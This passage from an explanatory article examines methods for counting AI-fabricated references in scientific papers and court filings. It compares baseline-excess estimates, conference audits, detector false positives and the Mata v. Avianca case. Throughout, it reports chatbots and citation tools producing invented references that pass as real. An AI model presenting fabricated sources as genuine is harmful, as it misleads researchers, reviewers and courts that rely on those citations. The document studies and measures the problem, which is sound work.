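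Zhao and colleagues estimated how many more references failed to match a known work than before language models came into use, but did not classify individual references as fabricated. The remaining gap could therefore be fabrications that Topaz's group missed, real references that Zhao's method counted as fabricated, or both. The published figures do not show the share of each.

### Counting the excess over earlier years

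Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central, SSRN, bioRxiv (biology) and arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science). They used a random tenth of the PubMed Central papers. They searched for each cited title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1 percent. A language model then removed entries that did not look like academic works, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33 percent, and a second attempt at reading the titles cut it to 1.54 percent. A Google Scholar search found some of the rest.

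Many of the references still unmatched were real works that the databases did not list or whose titles the software had garbled. The researchers compared different years rather than trying to separate these from the fabrications one by one. The unmatched share had been fairly stable from 2020 until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The researchers treated that share as the normal rate of failed matches and attributed the later excess to fabrication.

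This is the Rogan-Gladen correction from the previous section with a different source for the false-positive rate. Let u be the share of references unmatched now, b the share unmatched before language models, and d the share of fabricated references that fail to match. Then:

fabricated share = (u − b) / (d − b)

If nearly all fabricated references fail to match and b is small, the denominator is close to 1, so the answer is roughly the excess, u − b. Zhao and colleagues measured their false-positive rate on real papers instead of a test set, but those papers came from earlier years.

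The method can count fabrications that nobody could catch, because it does not require anyone to recognise a particular one. Suppose that every passage in the running example cites one source, and that before the organisation used AI, 2 percent of its sources were genuine interviews "on file" that no catalogue lists. A catalogue search now fails for 600 of the 10,000 sources: 200 genuine interviews and all 400 fabrications, 100 of which are invented interviews. Subtracting the 200 failures expected from the earlier rate leaves 400, the correct total. This includes the 100 invented interviews, which an overlap estimate would miss, even though nobody can tell them from the 200 genuine ones.

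Suppose the staff also conducted 300 interviews, up from 200. The search would fail for 700 sources, the estimate would be 500, and no one could detect the error from the count alone.

The same problem arises in the real audit if ordinary references from 2025 fail to match more often than those from 2021 did. Databases have had years to add the works that a 2021 paper cites, but much less time to add the newest works cited in a 2025 paper. Papers about AI also cite many blog posts and software pages, which the filter can misclassify as missing academic works. A change in how an archive formats its references can cause errors in the software that reads them. The excess in PubMed Central is only 0.27 percentage points, so if ordinary failures had risen by 0.1 points, the August estimate would fall from 8,140 to about 5,100.

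The excess could also understate the number of fabrications. If authors now use software that corrects the spelling and formatting of their references, fewer real references will fail to match.

Several findings are hard to explain by databases or software alone. The unmatched share rose in all four archives, although the researchers obtained the references in different ways, including from authors' source files, PDFs and Crossref's records. On arXiv, the authors named in the excess references were 22.2 percent less likely to match any existing researcher's profile. Slow indexing could explain missing titles, but not invented authors. The arXiv subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had higher rates (a correlation of 0.44), but this is weaker evidence because those subfields may also cite more material that the databases lack.

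Both groups found the steepest rise from mid-2024, well over a year after ChatGPT appeared, but they explain the lag differently. According to CIDRAP, Topaz's group points to publication delays of 100 to 200 days. But Zhao and colleagues found the same lag on arXiv, where papers appear without waiting for a journal. They suggest that the cause was later AI tools that search the web and compile citations automatically.

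Zhao and colleagues describe their estimate of 146,932 fabricated references across the four archives in 2025 as conservative. It assumes that the trends up to August continued until December. Because the PubMed Central sample covers only a tenth of the papers, the August figure of 8,140 is scaled up from an excess of roughly 800 references. Some features of the method lower the estimate, such as tolerating spelling mistakes and not counting real titles with invented authors. But the total is a lower bound only if ordinary failures did not become more common.

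### What moderators, reviewers and publishers let through

Zhao and colleagues also estimated how many fabricated references the usual checks remove. They obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected and compared their references with those in the accepted papers. By August 2025, fabrications made up 2.2 percent of the references in rejected manuscripts, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. But moderators rejected so few manuscripts that 78.8 percent of non-existent citations still reached the site.

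A catch rate of 21 percent probably overstates how many fabrications the moderators noticed. arXiv does not ask them to check reference lists, and a manuscript with invented sources may have been rejected for other faults.

To test peer review, the researchers compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions in PubMed Central. The published versions still contained 85.3 percent of the fabricated references. Some of the other 14.7 percent may have disappeared because the authors rewrote a passage for other reasons. But the comparison includes only preprints that a journal accepted, so it leaves out any paper that reviewers rejected because of its fabricated references.

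The catch rate is low partly because reviewers seldom check references. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers, including 30 who answered as reviewers. Of those 30, 77 percent said they did not check references thoroughly, and 80 percent had never suspected a fake reference in a submission. The sample is small, but the answers are consistent with the bioRxiv result.

Retraction Watch reports that by February 2026, publishers had taken no action on more than 98 percent of the papers in which Topaz's group found fabricated references. A count based on corrections and retractions would therefore have included fewer than one in fifty of these papers.

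### When a fabricated reference enters the catalogue

Google Scholar lists works even if it has found them only in other papers' reference lists, so a fabricated reference in a published paper can get its own entry. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) describe a nonexistent 2024 conference paper on "distraction-based attack prompts" that Google Scholar listed and at least two papers cited.

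Copying then makes the fabrication look more credible. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 73 percent of respondents said they mostly take references from Google Scholar's "Cite" button, and 41.5 percent of authors said they paste in references without checking them. Xu and colleagues also traced a wrong title for a real paper through 16 conference papers. The error probably came from the citation button on OpenReview, which many conferences use to manage submissions.

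Such entries weaken every later check that relies on the catalogue. Zhao and colleagues accept a reference as valid if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited a work with the same title. Once enough authors have copied a fabricated reference, the method counts it as real. This lowers d in the formula above. If 100 of the 400 fabrications in the running example had catalogue entries, the excess would drop to 300.

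Zhao and colleagues found that the share of references that match no real publication but already appear in Google Scholar as cited works has risen steeply since 2024 in all four archives. Audits of recent papers may therefore miss a growing share of fabrications, especially if the audits take place long after publication.

### Different counts for the same conference

More than one group has checked the several thousand papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of them. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues list 100 confirmed fabrications in 53 papers, or 1.1 percent of those scanned, though the article also gives the number of papers as 51. Some fabrications are easy to spot, such as a reference to a real paper that gives its authors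 as "John Doe and Jane Smith".

Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) found a much higher rate in *Phantom References*, even though they counted a paper only if at least two of its references were probably fabricated, while GPTZero's list requires only one. By their count, roughly one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025 meets that threshold, or about 240 of 4,841.

One explanation is that GPTZero's list is incomplete. Shmatko and colleagues write that the scan turned up hundreds of fabricated citations, but published only 100 that they had confirmed. Russinovich and colleagues report probable cases found by a program that searches several databases and then the web.

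The definition may also matter. Russinovich and colleagues count a reference to a real work if its list of authors is substantially wrong. An AI system may have invented the names, but people and databases make such mistakes too. For example, Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry that left out a paper's first author. GPTZero's list also includes real titles with invented authors, so the definition probably explains only part of the difference.

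False alarms could explain some of the rest. Badalova and Mayr checked 104 references by hand, then used them to test RefChecker, the program that Russinovich and colleagues built. It caught 32 of the 33 faulty references but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. The other four programs they tested flagged between 20 and 53 of the sound references. RefChecker's false-positive rate cannot have been this high in the conference audit, where the reported share of fabricated references was usually below 1 percent. But even a small false-positive rate matters when a conference's papers contain hundreds of thousands of references. ICLR, another AI conference, used an automated checker on its 2026 submissions and reported a significant false-positive rate, according to the *HALLMARK* paper.

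Checking flags by hand removes most false alarms but takes a lot of work. Xu and colleagues ran a program on 2.2 million references from eight AI and security conferences between 2020 and 2025. It flagged 2,530, and 16 people spent about a month looking them up. More than half (1,301) were real works, and another 490 were websites and other non-academic sources. The remaining 739 were invalid. Nobody could trace 603 of them, and the other 136 had serious errors such as a wrong title. The program compared only titles, so it would have passed the reference credited to "John Doe and Jane Smith".

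Their figures also show why a count of untraceable references needs a baseline. In 2025, 1.61 percent of papers, or about 235, had at least one invalid reference. The average for 2020 to 2024 was 0.89 percent, and at that rate 130 papers would have had one anyway. That leaves an excess of about 105 papers, fewer than half of the 235. This comparison may understate the effect of AI, because the earlier years include 2023 and 2024, when many researchers were already using chatbots.

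Sakai and colleagues audited papers from three language processing conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, for 2024 and 2025. They extracted about 742,000 references from 17,842 papers and selected the references that mentioned one of these conferences or arXiv. They then searched databases for the titles and checked the unmatched ones by hand. They found 295 papers with at least one fabricated reference, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. The share of such papers reached 3.7 percent at EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference.

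Sakai and colleagues call these numbers a lower bound. Their selection left out invented references to other journals and conferences, and they gave the papers the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases. They also stopped checking a paper after finding one fabrication, so the audit does not show the total number of fabrications.

| Audit | Papers | What a paper must contain to count | Share of papers |
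|---|---|---|---|
| Shmatko and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | One confirmed fabricated reference | 1.1% |
| Xu and colleagues | NeurIPS 2020–2025 | One untraceable reference or one with a serious error | 1.5% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | Two references to non-existent works or with substantially wrong authors | About 5% |
| Sakai and colleagues | EMNLP 2025 | One fabricated reference, mainly among those mentioning ACL conferences or arXiv | 3.7% |

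These percentages cannot be used to rank the conferences because the definitions and methods differ so much. For example, the two percentages for NeurIPS 2025 differ by a factor of more than four.

Sakai and colleagues argue that only reviewers with expertise close to the cited work are likely to notice a fabricated reference, and that for anyone else it is nearly impossible in the time available. Most affected papers contain only a few fabrications among dozens of genuine references. At EMNLP 2025, several of the areas with the highest rates of fabricated references were new, including AI agents and the safety of language models, and the researchers suggest that qualified reviewers may be hard to find for such topics. That would fit the Deloitte case, in which only a specialist noticed the non-existent book. But researchers in these areas may also use AI tools more, so the high rates are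 not clear evidence of weaker reviewing.

The number of unmatched references in a paper is a better sign of fabrication than any single unmatched reference. Only 5 percent of papers with exactly one unmatched reference contained a fabrication, compared with 61 percent of those with four and all ten papers with nine or more. A single unmatched reference is usually the result of a misread title, but several in one paper seldom are. Checking only papers with four or more unmatched references would have reduced the number to examine from 2,950 to 77, but it would have found only 59 of the 295 papers with fabrications.

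Fabricated references also appear in conference papers in other fields. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, found 30 fabricated references in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026. At one 2026 conference, 2.3 percent of papers had at least one fabricated reference. Most of the references that had looked suspicious cited real works but had errors in the details.

### An audit that created its own fabrications

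A faulty program can make a sound set of papers look full of invented references. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) withdrew a figure reported in the paper's first version in January. For that version, İlter had examined 50 recent surveys of language model research and classified 939 of their 5,514 citations (17.0 percent) as "phantoms" that led to no existing work. A reader's question about the numbers prompted İlter to recheck them.

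The first audit had extracted the references from PDF files, which often loses spaces. A DOI followed by a web address became one string, which the program looked up as a single identifier. When the lookup failed, the program recorded the identifier as invented. It also treated fragments of tables and captions as citations and reported them as works it could not find.

For the new audit, İlter read the reference lists from the authors' source files. Of the 939 supposed phantoms, 731 corresponded to references in those files, and the other 208 matched none. The new program verified 652 of the 731 automatically. İlter reviewed the doubtful cases by hand, with help from the AI model Claude, and found that none of the 939 was a fabrication.

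The surveys did contain fabricated references, but the first audit missed them all. İlter found 13 among the 9,012 references that could be checked, or 0.14 percent. Nine were in the 16 papers, out of 50, whose reference lists the original program had failed to read. The first audit's precision and catch rate were therefore both zero, yet its headline figure was more than 100 times the corrected one.

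The automatic checks remained unreliable even with better data. The new program put only 5 of the 13 fabrications in the categories for missing or mismatched works. It classified the other 8 as partial matches because their titles resembled those of real papers. Nine of the 13 were what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine parts of real publications with invented details. Two had the correct arXiv number of the paper they distorted, so a program that checked only the number would have accepted them.

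Zhao's method offers some protection against errors like those in the first audit. Subtracting the baseline removes real references that were garbled in extraction if their share is the same every year, but does not help if the share changes. Of the 326 references that İlter reviewed by hand, 79 were blog posts, model descriptions, theses and similar sources that the program had not recognised as such. If papers cite more of these sources each year, the increase could create an excess without any fabrication.

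İlter's rate is also lower than the 0.39 percent that Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv in August 2025, although they found higher rates in computer science than in most fields. İlter gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.25 percent, but that interval assumes each reference is independent. Eleven of the 13 fabrications came from two papers, so the uncertainty is considerably larger. A sample of 50 surveys is too small to show that Zhao's estimate is too high, but İlter's lower rate is a reason not to treat that estimate as a firm minimum.

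### Invented cases in court filings

Fabricated references in court filings are usually to earlier decisions. In the best-known early example, the 2023 New York case *Mata v. Avianca*, the airline's lawyers told the judge they could not find several decisions the other side had cited. ChatGPT had invented them. Large firms make the same mistake. Zhao and colleagues cite an April 2026 *New York Times* report in which a top law firm said AI "hallucinations" had created errors in a court filing.

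The legal researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a widely used public database of decisions in which a court found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on material invented by AI. The database is not meant to count all the filings that contain such material.

A fabrication appears in the database only if the opposing lawyer, the judge or court staff look up the cited case and find that it does not exist. The court then has to mention the problem in a decision, and someone has to find that decision and add it. If each of these three steps happened half the time, the database would contain one in eight of the filings with fabrications. The real proportions are unknown, so the number of entries is only a lower bound. That number can also grow because judges have become more suspicious, even if lawyers submit no more invented cases than before.

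Zhao and colleagues expect fabrications to be harder to detect in legal filings than in science, where the databases are better. That may be too pessimistic about citations, because legal databases list most published decisions and an opposing lawyer, unlike most peer reviewers, has a strong incentive to look them up. This check is weaker when the other side has no lawyer or the case settles before anyone examines the filing closely.

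A random sample of filings would give a better estimate than a list of known cases. An auditor could draw filings from 2021 and from 2026, look up every decision they cite, and compare the share that can't be found in each year. The 2021 filings would give a baseline for typing errors and unpublished decisions, as the older papers did for Zhao and colleagues.
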